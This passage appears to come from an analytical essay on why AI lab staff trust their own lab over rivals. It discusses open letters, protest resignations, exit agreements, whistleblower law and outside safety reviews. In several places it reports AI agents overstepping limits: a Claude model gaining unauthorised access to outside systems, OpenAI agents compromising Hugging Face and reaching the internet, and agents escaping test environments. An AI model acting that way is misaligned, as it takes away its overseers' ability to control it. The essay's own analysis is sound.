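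Some staff may have thought the board was incompetent. In the letter, they complained that it had never provided written evidence for its allegations. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who didn't sign, agreed that the board should resign but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent replacement. He also said there was pressure to sign.

All these motives led to the same action, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much each one mattered. Researchers could learn more from the order in which people signed and the number of shares each held. If new recruits with nothing to sell had signed as early as everyone else, money would look less important. A secret ballot would have helped distinguish loyalty from fear of retaliation. Even then, people may have found it hard to separate their own motives, since the same event threatened their friends, work and savings.

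In the letter, staff said they were prepared to leave OpenAI and its nonprofit board as long as they could keep their colleagues and leaders, which suggests they were more loyal to those people than to the organization. Rival companies were trying to recruit them individually at the time. But the threat to leave may have been partly a bluff. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays reports that staff had little wish to work at Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic, and that they worried about losing money by moving.

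The signatories also objected that the board had said allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". They presented this as obviously outrageous. But OpenAI's stated mission was to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and closing a dangerous company could conceivably serve that mission better than keeping it open. People who equate their group's survival with its purpose will find this hard to consider, though the board had also given the signatories very little reason to think the company was dangerous.

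### When staff took a rival's side

Lab staff don't always side with their own company. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. During the dispute, more than 300 Google employees and over 60 OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to support Anthropic's position.

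The signatories asked their employers to refuse the same terms Anthropic had refused, even though Anthropic stood to lose a customer that their employers could gain. This suggests they cared about more than their own lab winning. The Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the military.

This is good evidence that staff don't automatically oppose whatever helps a rival, but weaker evidence that they have no group loyalty. People belong to several groups at once, and a common opponent can make a wider group matter more to them. Google and OpenAI staff may have seen Anthropic's researchers as fellow AI researchers under pressure from the government, rather than as competitors. If so, they might trust a slowdown that researchers at every lab helped design more readily than one that seemed to favour a single company.

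The 60 signatories were also little more than 1% of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees, whereas 97% of staff signed to bring back Altman in 2023. That comparison exaggerates the difference in feeling, because staff in 2023 believed their own jobs were at risk and had much more reason to sign. An OpenAI researcher could also have agreed with Anthropic about surveillance and signed the letter without thinking Anthropic would be safer with superintelligence, and still hoped that OpenAI would build it first.

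Some staff know their rivals much better than others do. Korbak worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and he, Wang and Balesni helped start a paper with researchers from across the industry about monitoring the reasoning that models write out. People with such ties can judge at least some of their rivals from experience. If their trust gaps were much smaller than those of colleagues who had worked at only one lab, unfamiliarity would probably explain a good part of the distrust between labs.

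## What do resignations and whistleblower statements show?

Jacob Coxon is one of the few people who have worked at two frontier labs and then spoken openly about both. After he resigned in September 2026, he still thought Anthropic was much more responsible than OpenAI, but he didn't think it should race to win. Others who have left labs in protest mostly criticised the lab they left. Until 2024, some of them risked losing much of their savings by doing so.

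### Coxon's verdicts on OpenAI and Anthropic

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026. At both companies he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, so his job was to make models more capable rather than to make them safe.

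Coxon judged Anthropic more favorably than OpenAI. In his resignation thread, which Calcalist quotes at length, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well but were locked in a race. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) relays a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

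This is consistent with Coxon's claim that neither company was acting responsibly, because he was objecting to the decision to race rather than to particular lapses. According to The Next Web, he did not call the safety work at either lab fake, but he thought it was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone to build something so dangerous. He expected the pressure to do more damage later, because a company that has to race ends up cutting corners in its oversight.

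In the two-lab model, Coxon trusts Anthropic more than its rival but doubts that winning justifies the haste. He suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements to follow.

He had given up his Anthropic shares but still held equity in OpenAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI beat Anthropic. Yet he rated OpenAI lower. If equity were the main cause of trust gaps, we would expect the opposite. Still, he is only one person, and he had moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. He also spent four months there and more than two years at OpenAI, so he had less time to discover Anthropic's faults.

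Some of those faults would have been hard for anyone to notice. Gonzales reports that Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the company in January. Anthropic found this only by going back through its records. A pretraining researcher who hasn't seen safety compromised could easily have missed something similar.

### What leaving cost him

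Coxon told Axios that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any of their shares vest. He left after four months, so his first shares would have vested around early November, shortly before the company went public.

Suppose his grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years. Waiting two more months would have earned him $500,000, and staying all four years would have earned him the full $4 million, plus any rise in the share price.

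Giving up money like this makes it more likely that he meant what he said, since someone who only wanted attention could have waited for the shares first. His warning is also hard to dismiss as marketing, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But he could be sincere and still be wrong, as were the mortgage bankers who bought houses near the top of the market.

Some critics dispute how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, mentions a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed only six weeks. Marcus (2026) replies in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that people trying to discredit Coxon have spread lies about how long he stayed, possibly based on an inaccurate AI-generated profile. Even four months is a short time to judge a company with thousands of staff, though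 it also gave him less time to grow attached to it.

### What his critics got right

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) praises Coxon for giving up the shares but complains that he produced no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed nothing secret about its practices.

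Krietzberg is right, and Coxon himself acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Readers could fairly have demanded proof if he had accused Anthropic of negligence, but he said he hadn't seen any corners cut, and it is already well known that the labs are racing. Forlini also wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation, which is a little unfair because he said in his thread that stopping a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

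Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but well placed to report how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think. Coxon's account of his colleagues is more useful than his views on extinction for explaining why staff want their own lab to win. Current Anthropic staff backed up the most startling claim in that account, that they really do fear extinction.

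In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) called the extinction claim preposterous and blamed it on the culture inside the labs. Groups can talk themselves into fear as well as confidence, but lab culture can't be the only source of the fear. Machine learning researchers in the AI Impacts survey also took the danger seriously, and most AI researchers do not work at frontier labs.

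People who leave labs can also be badly wrong about timing. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer had presumably seen OpenAI's unreleased work but was still wrong. This is a reason to trust former employees' accounts of past events more than their predictions, though one failed forecast doesn't show that later ones will fail, especially now that AI does much more of the labs' research.

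### Why so many people agreed with him at once

Coxon's thread got more than 100 million views, far more than earlier warnings. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Leike and Sharma were both more senior in AI safety than Coxon.

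Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the reaction to fear, which attracts attention, and to a public that was already anxious. Coxon also thought it was mostly timing, since AI agents had recently been escaping from their test environments. Lichtenberg adds that a belief can spread just because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true, so a large audience doesn't make a warning more credible.

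The same caution could apply to the lab staff who spoke up after him. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that his thread prompted a wave of warnings from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. If they were copying one another, ten warnings would be little more evidence than one. But paddo reports that Mowshowitz saw a "preference cascade", in which people who already hold a view privately feel able to admit it once others have. In that case, each warning is separate evidence of what someone thinks. The second explanation seems more likely for the best-known supporters, since Hubinger and Marks had both signed Pacing the Frontier six weeks earlier.

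Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. But in an essay published the day before, Amodei wrote that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, notes that Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon left because he doubted that any company could keep such a promise in a race, so he and Amodei could agree about the danger but disagree about whether to trust Anthropic with it.

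Some sceptics suspected a coordinated campaign because The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. As paddo says, this looks like an ordinary press embargo. It shows that Coxon wanted publicity, as you would expect of someone who thinks the public is in danger.

### Earlier departures and what they were about

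People who resign from labs have varied complaints, and some of the most quoted resignations have little to do with how fast labs move.

| Person | Lab they left | Main complaint | Did they object to racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, February 2024 | OpenAI could not be relied on to make responsible decisions about AGI alone | Partly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as it neared AGI | Yes |
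| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety came second to products | Not mainly |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, late 2024 | Racing leaves less chance of solving alignment in time | Yes |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Pressure to set aside important values | He didn't say |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | No |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Both labs are racing to superintelligence | Yes |

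Saunders, a safety researcher who spent three years at OpenAI, gave some of the most specific evidence. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Outsiders could in principle check this claim by asking for the security records. His testimony is a reason to trust OpenAI less, but by itself it doesn't show that any other lab was more secure.

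Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI and lost confidence that it would act responsibly once AGI was close. He told The New York Times in June 2024 that the company was recklessly racing to reach AGI first. He also alleged that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from their joint safety board. Like Saunders, he both reported something he said had already happened and judged what OpenAI would do later, and only the report could be checked at the time.

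Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI, left after four years. Fortune (2025) reports that he called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble". He argued that no lab had solved alignment and that racing faster made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. His complaint is about the whole industry, so it gives no reason to prefer one of OpenAI's competitors.

Sharma led a team working on safeguards at Anthropic. His resignation is much harder to interpret, because the company's critics can read his farewell letter as an accusation and its supporters can read it as a fond goodbye. In the letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, published under the name mrinank, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only from AI. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. But he also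 praised his colleagues' sincerity and willingness to make difficult decisions. He named no decision that he thought was wrong and said nothing directly about how fast Anthropic should go.

Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned the same week in an essay for The New York Times. According to Tech Brew (2026), she compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's and worried about advertising next to the very personal things people tell ChatGPT. Her criticism bears on whether OpenAI puts revenue ahead of its users, and someone who thinks it does might also trust it less with superintelligence. But she could have held the same view of advertising and still thought AI development should go faster.

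Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) groups Sharma and Hitzig with two co-founders who left xAI within 24 hours of each other, and describes a wave of people raising alarms about safety, ethics and speed. It gives no reason for the xAI departures. Counting all four departures as protests against the race would be a mistake, because three of the people are not known to have objected to it and the fourth gave a different reason for leaving.

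Researchers have also left Google over safety. Axios mentions several such resignations before Coxon's and points out that these people left after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. If so, they gave up less money by leaving, which makes their resignations weaker evidence of sincerity, but they had also had much longer to learn how the company worked. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, left in 2023 after about ten years at Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Like Coxon, he didn't accuse his employer of carelessness, and he said at the time that Google had acted very responsibly.

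### Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike and Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had also struggled to get enough computing power for its research, although OpenAI had promised in 2023 to give this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than two weeks after resigning, he joined Anthropic to do similar work.

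Leike left a frontier lab he distrusted and joined another, which then competed more strongly with the first. We would expect this from someone with a large trust gap. If he had thought racing was the main problem, a university or nonprofit would have been a more natural choice.

But Leike may not have cared much about which lab won. His complaint was partly that he couldn't do his research properly, and Anthropic had the large models and computing he needed. Carlsmith's argument that safety work can be worth doing even at a harmful company would also have justified the move. To tell these motives apart, we would need to know whether he would have turned down the same job, with the same resources, at a lab he thought was no safer than OpenAI.

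People who move to a rival also give up less than people who leave the industry. Leike gave up whatever OpenAI equity had not vested, but he could expect a new grant from Anthropic and kept his place in the field. Coxon had already made the same move and later decided it wasn't enough.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked them to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed.

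Under OpenAI's documents, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. The release contained the promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales in which they could turn their equity into cash, so even those who kept their equity might have been unable to sell it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned. He had already earned that equity and was willing to lose it to be free to speak. Coxon lost shares because he left before he had earned them, and would have lost them even if he had stayed silent. Kokotajlo's refusal is therefore better evidence than Coxon's loss that the person leaving thought he might have something important to say.

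After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents bearing his signature that gave OpenAI this power. He may not have read them closely, but departing staff could hardly have been expected to know that the company would not use the power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

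We can't assume that people who left OpenAI without complaint before May 2024 were satisfied with it, because they may have been paid under these agreements not to complain. An employee who saw dozens of people leave on apparently good terms would have had some reason to trust the company more, without knowing that some of them had signed away the right to criticise it.

### Anthropic's agreements and the duty of confidentiality

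Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024, after a critic raised the matter on LessWrong, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged there that some severance agreements had included them. He said the company had begun removing the terms in June and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also said it regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal they had signed. In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

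The known facts about Anthropic are less serious than those about OpenAI, because McCandlish described agreements that came with severance pay rather than a threat to equity people had already earned. But an Anthropic employee who was shocked in early 2024 by how OpenAI treated departing staff would probably not have known that their own employer had asked people for similar promises. This is a small example of how staff can overestimate the difference between two labs even when they are right about which one is worse.

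Ordinary confidentiality agreements still limit what departing staff can say. Sharma wrote about the pressures on Anthropic's values in two internal documents, one about making the company more transparent and accountable to its own staff. He wanted to publish them but said confidentiality agreements prevented him. Labs have good reasons for such agreements, since a document about safety might also describe how to train a model or get around its safeguards. But readers can't tell whether Sharma's letter is vague because he had nothing specific to report or because confidentiality kept him from giving specifics.

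Forlini's request for emails and screenshots runs into the same problem. Former staff who published them could be sued, so those who obey their contracts will tend to sound vague. A serious accusation still needs evidence, but vagueness is weaker evidence that someone has nothing to say when they aren't free to publish.

Fear of losing a job also matters. After OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, staff who weren't sure whose account to believe may have decided it was safer to say nothing. Staff whose visas depend on their employer have even more to lose.

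### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees tried to change these rules with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former AI lab employees asked labs to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish critics by taking away vested equity. They wanted an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and a culture that allowed open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. Their most ambitious request was that labs not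 retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. An employee who reports that a lab is training models faster than it can understand them usually can't point to a law the lab has broken, as someone reporting falsified accounts at a bank could.

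People could sign the letter without being alarmed about their own employer, though it is often cited as evidence of alarm inside the labs. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, said he had no particular concern about either company that he wanted to report. He wanted staff to have the right to report concerns in case they needed it. Similarly, some people later signed Pacing the Frontier because they wanted to have the option of slowing down.

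### What the law protects in late 2026

California has since adopted part of what they asked for. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects staff who report that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no other law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

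SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of critical safety incidents. They apply to reports made to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to social media posts or interviews with journalists. Coxon trained models and took his case to the public, so he probably would not have met either condition. His general complaint that the labs are racing might not have been specific enough either.

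The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in late 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The rules can also protect someone who goes public, but usually only if official channels have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. They cover only actual or reasonably suspected breaches of the law, and developing AI quickly isn't one. It is less clear how much the rules would help an engineer in San Francisco who reports an American employer to the EU.

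US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with support from both parties in May 2025. It would protect staff who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Companies could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill would cover many more employees than SB 53's special rules do, but it too mainly protects reports to officials. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

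None of these laws gives staff a general right to tell the public that their lab is moving too fast. They can still give that opinion, as Coxon did. But if they want to support it with internal documents, they mostly have to take them to a government office, so the public will keep hearing more opinions than evidence.

### How much a resignation can prove

People who resign in protest are not typical of their colleagues. Suppose a lab has 5,300 staff, as Anthropic did when it went public, and the true chance that it causes a catastrophe is 20%. Staff estimates of that risk are normally distributed around 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and anyone whose estimate is above 45% quits. That cut-off is 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so about 0.6% of staff, or 33 people, leave. They are all sincere, but each has overestimated the risk by at least 25 points.

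If the true risk were 30%, the cut-off would be only 1.5 standard deviations above the average and about 350 people would leave. We would expect some alarmed resignations from any large lab, so a single one is very weak evidence of how dangerous the lab is, but the number of them could be strong evidence.

Outsiders can count only the people who speak publicly. If one in ten of the 33 leavers goes public, we hear from about three people. If the more dangerous lab has about ten times as many leavers but only one in a hundred goes public, we hear from three or four there as well. A lab with strict exit agreements can therefore look as safe as a lab with a tenth as many worried leavers.

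Contented staff rarely make news either, because people don't usually announce that they are staying at a lab like Anthropic because its safety reviews seem thorough. But staying doesn't prove that someone trusts the lab, since Hubinger shares much of Coxon's fear and stayed. The Next Web suggests that the two men disagree about whether fear of a less careful rival is a good enough reason to keep working. If that is right, the decision to leave is better evidence of a person's view of the race than of how dangerous they think AI is.

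People who resign have motives of their own. Gizmodo reports that Coxon might become an independent commentator or work for an organisation that audits AI companies, and that he will have more choices than before he posted his thread. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. These jobs would make little sense if AI turned out to be harmless. Coxon could not have counted on becoming famous, though, because earlier resignations had attracted far less attention.

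Giving up a fortune to leave a lab is good evidence of what someone believed when they left, but it may also make them slower to change their mind. People tend to adjust their beliefs to fit what they have freely chosen to do, as in the experiments on praising a boring task, and someone who made that sacrifice would find it very unpleasant to conclude later that the lab was safe after all. Any surviving record of what they wrote or told colleagues before they decided to leave is more useful.

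The number of people who have left in protest is an unreliable way to compare labs. Nolan notes that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff before Coxon, and that most had been aimed at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff could reasonably count this in their favour. But Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees until late 2024, so there were fewer people to leave. People who were unhappy with safety at OpenAI could also move to Anthropic, as Leike and Coxon did, and continue doing frontier research. An unhappy researcher at Anthropic who already thinks it is the most responsible lab has nowhere better to go, and may stay and say nothing.

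## Is staff members' trust in their own lab deserved?

Critics of AI labs often dismiss staff who vouch for their employer, arguing that they would do so whether or not it deserved trust. The criticism has some merit, but it doesn't show which lab is safest. Outside checks could, and so far they suggest that the leading labs are more careful than some of their competitors. They give little reason to trust either Anthropic or OpenAI much more than the other.

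### The argument from bias

Written out in full, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. Staff at a lab would believe it was the safest whether or not it was.
2. If people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence for it.
3. So outsiders should ignore what staff believe about which lab is safest.

The experiments on bias make it plausible that staff would favour their own lab even if it were no safer than the others. But staff opinion also responds to what labs do. Jan Leike left OpenAI because he thought it was neglecting safety, and Daniel Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence in it. It is therefore too strong to say that staff would trust their own lab whether or not it was safer.

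Suppose instead that staff are biased but not hopelessly so. An outsider thinks either of two labs is equally likely to be the safer one, and asks a randomly chosen employee of the first. The employee would name their own lab 90% of the time if it really was safer, and 60% of the time if it wasn't. If they do name it, the outsider should become 60% sure that it is safer:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

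That is weak evidence, but it would be worthless only if the employee were equally likely to vouch for the lab in both cases. If the employee instead says the other lab is safer, the outsider's confidence in the first lab should fall from 50% to 20%. Criticism from biased staff is therefore much stronger evidence than praise, provided we chose whom to ask, because someone who volunteers a criticism may be one unusually worried person among thousands.

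Ten employees who vouched for the lab independently would make the outsider 98% sure. But colleagues read the same internal documents and talk to each other, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one. Staff at the second lab will probably vouch for theirs too, which offsets much of that evidence. Still, if both groups were equally loyal, and 90% of staff at one lab trusted their own lab most but only 60% did at the other, that would favour the first.

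### What a motive doesn't prove

Defenders of the labs reply, correctly, that a motive does not make a belief false. Critics therefore can't conclude that a lab is dangerous just because its staff are paid to trust it. An outsider who ignores staff opinion goes back to their starting estimate of 50%, not down to 10%.

Having a motive to trust their lab doesn't make staff members' reasons wrong. If an engineer says that their lab tests every model for a month before release, outsiders can ask for the test records, which are the same whether or not the engineer owns shares in the lab.

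Critics have careers and communities too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which according to Nolan sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. His organisation will matter more if people think labs can't be trusted to set their own. A reader who discounts an Anthropic engineer's praise because of the engineer's job should discount Adler's criticism a little for the same reason, though this is no reason to think he is wrong.

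The best reply is that insiders have private evidence about their lab, though they have less of it than one might expect. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models helping anyone to build a biological weapon, and first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that the filters had not been running on some of its traffic until April, a gap of eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. An employee who assured friends during those months that the filters covered everything would have been wrong, despite being sincere and well placed to know.

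### Staff who could have joined another lab

Staff might also wonder what to make of their own confidence. Philosophers have written about what people should do when they learn that something irrelevant has shaped one of their beliefs. G. A. Cohen noticed that people who had trained at Oxford, as he had, mostly accepted a distinction between statements true because of what words mean and statements true because of how the world is. People who had trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen had to suppose that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, although his choice of university had no bearing on who was right. An Anthropic employee who nearly took a job at OpenAI is in much the same position.

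Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that discoveries like Cohen's do much by themselves to undermine a belief. Every belief has causes, and many of those causes are accidents. Cohen's case is unsettling in large part because clever people at Harvard disagreed with him, which he already knew.

Katia Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief should lower your confidence in that belief only to the extent that the discovery gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or the reasoning behind it. Vavova doesn't require independent reason to think you are right, because nobody could supply that for all their beliefs at once, and we would end up doubting everything.

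Lab staff may fail her test. Suppose four labs have equal numbers of staff, and everyone thinks their own lab is the safest. At most one of the four groups is right. If all you knew about a person was that they worked at one of these labs and trusted it most, you would give them at most a 25% chance of being right. An employee can't raise that chance by pointing to the careful colleagues they see every day, because staff at the other three labs can do the same. The employee needs evidence that staff at the other labs lack, such as findings from someone who has examined more than one lab.

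Nobody knows whether staff are really that uniformly loyal. The problem affects only how they rank the labs. An employee could have excellent grounds for thinking that their lab follows its own rules but very poor grounds for thinking that it follows them better than a rival does. The ranking has to be based on independent checks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. It has generally agreed with the company's conclusions about how dangerous its current models are, but has sometimes found the arguments for them weak.

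The most favorable assessment was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which judged that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but called for more analysis in places.

METR's reviewers were harsher two months later. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed about the risk but thought the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which had a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The reviewers would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if they had seen only the company's case, but later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded them.

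The most important disagreement was about speed. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold there, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause.

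*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with the private version that METR's evaluators could read, where the estimate was less certain. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

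METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR's own estimate was that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was hardly a gross error. But it put the company on the more convenient side of its own threshold when its staff weren't confident that it belonged there.

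The survey mistake and the wording about speed both made Anthropic look safer. Two cases are too few to establish a habit, but they are what we would expect if the company were biased. Oddly, the people who wrote the private version admitted the doubt, so they don't seem to have been deceiving themselves. What the company published was more reassuring than what its staff wrote privately, which makes the public document an unreliable guide to what insiders think.

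Anthropic then moved quite quickly. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a filing early in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and by 10 November had declared the threshold met based on the models it expected to build. Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but did not work on the assessment, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

This evidence tests Anthropic's view of itself, but whether a trust gap is deserved also depends on its rivals. The closest thing to a comparison is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came from an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It assesses the risk that AI agents used inside these companies could start running outside the developer's control. The exercise was a pilot that covered a single month, but because one evaluator put the same questions to all four labs, the answers are more useful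 for ranking them than any number of reviews of one lab.

### What the labs said before their models misbehaved

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI promised to put strong safeguards on highly capable models before releasing them, but required safeguards during development only for a more extreme level of capability. The agents that compromised Hugging Face in 2026 were still in OpenAI's testing process. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Most of OpenAI's published protections came too late to address this danger, as did most outside testing, which usually took place shortly before a model's release.

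In January 2026, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic had not yet discovered the incident in February, when it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as very low, even though its own records held evidence against that rating. It raised the rating to low in its August report.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the August report, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

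Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that from late August, new cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two. OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to rank on this evidence. Some of OpenAI's agents reached the open internet without the company's knowledge, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice its own incident. A lab that searches its records carefully will also report more incidents than one that doesn't, so the more honest lab could look worse.

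### Safety grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the labs. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic had the highest overall score, with a C+. OpenAI also received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each received a D. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

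Staff at the top three labs could reasonably cite these grades as a reason to trust their employer more than Meta or xAI. The grades do little to justify an Anthropic employee's wish to beat OpenAI, since both labs got the same letter. Every lab also did badly on the subject that matters most in deciding whether staff should trust their own lab over its rivals.

The grades have limits. The panel relied heavily on what companies had published or chose to tell the institute, so a lab gets credit for writing a good policy as well as following one. The institute also organised the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral about how fast AI should be developed, though that gives it no obvious reason to prefer one lab to another. The panel finished its work before the incidents of 2026.

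### Promises the labs have changed

Staff who trust their lab with superintelligence are mostly trusting it to behave well later, when the pressure will be greater. We can't observe that behavior yet, but we can look at whether labs kept earlier promises once they became inconvenient.

| Lab | Earlier promise | What changed | Reason the lab gave |
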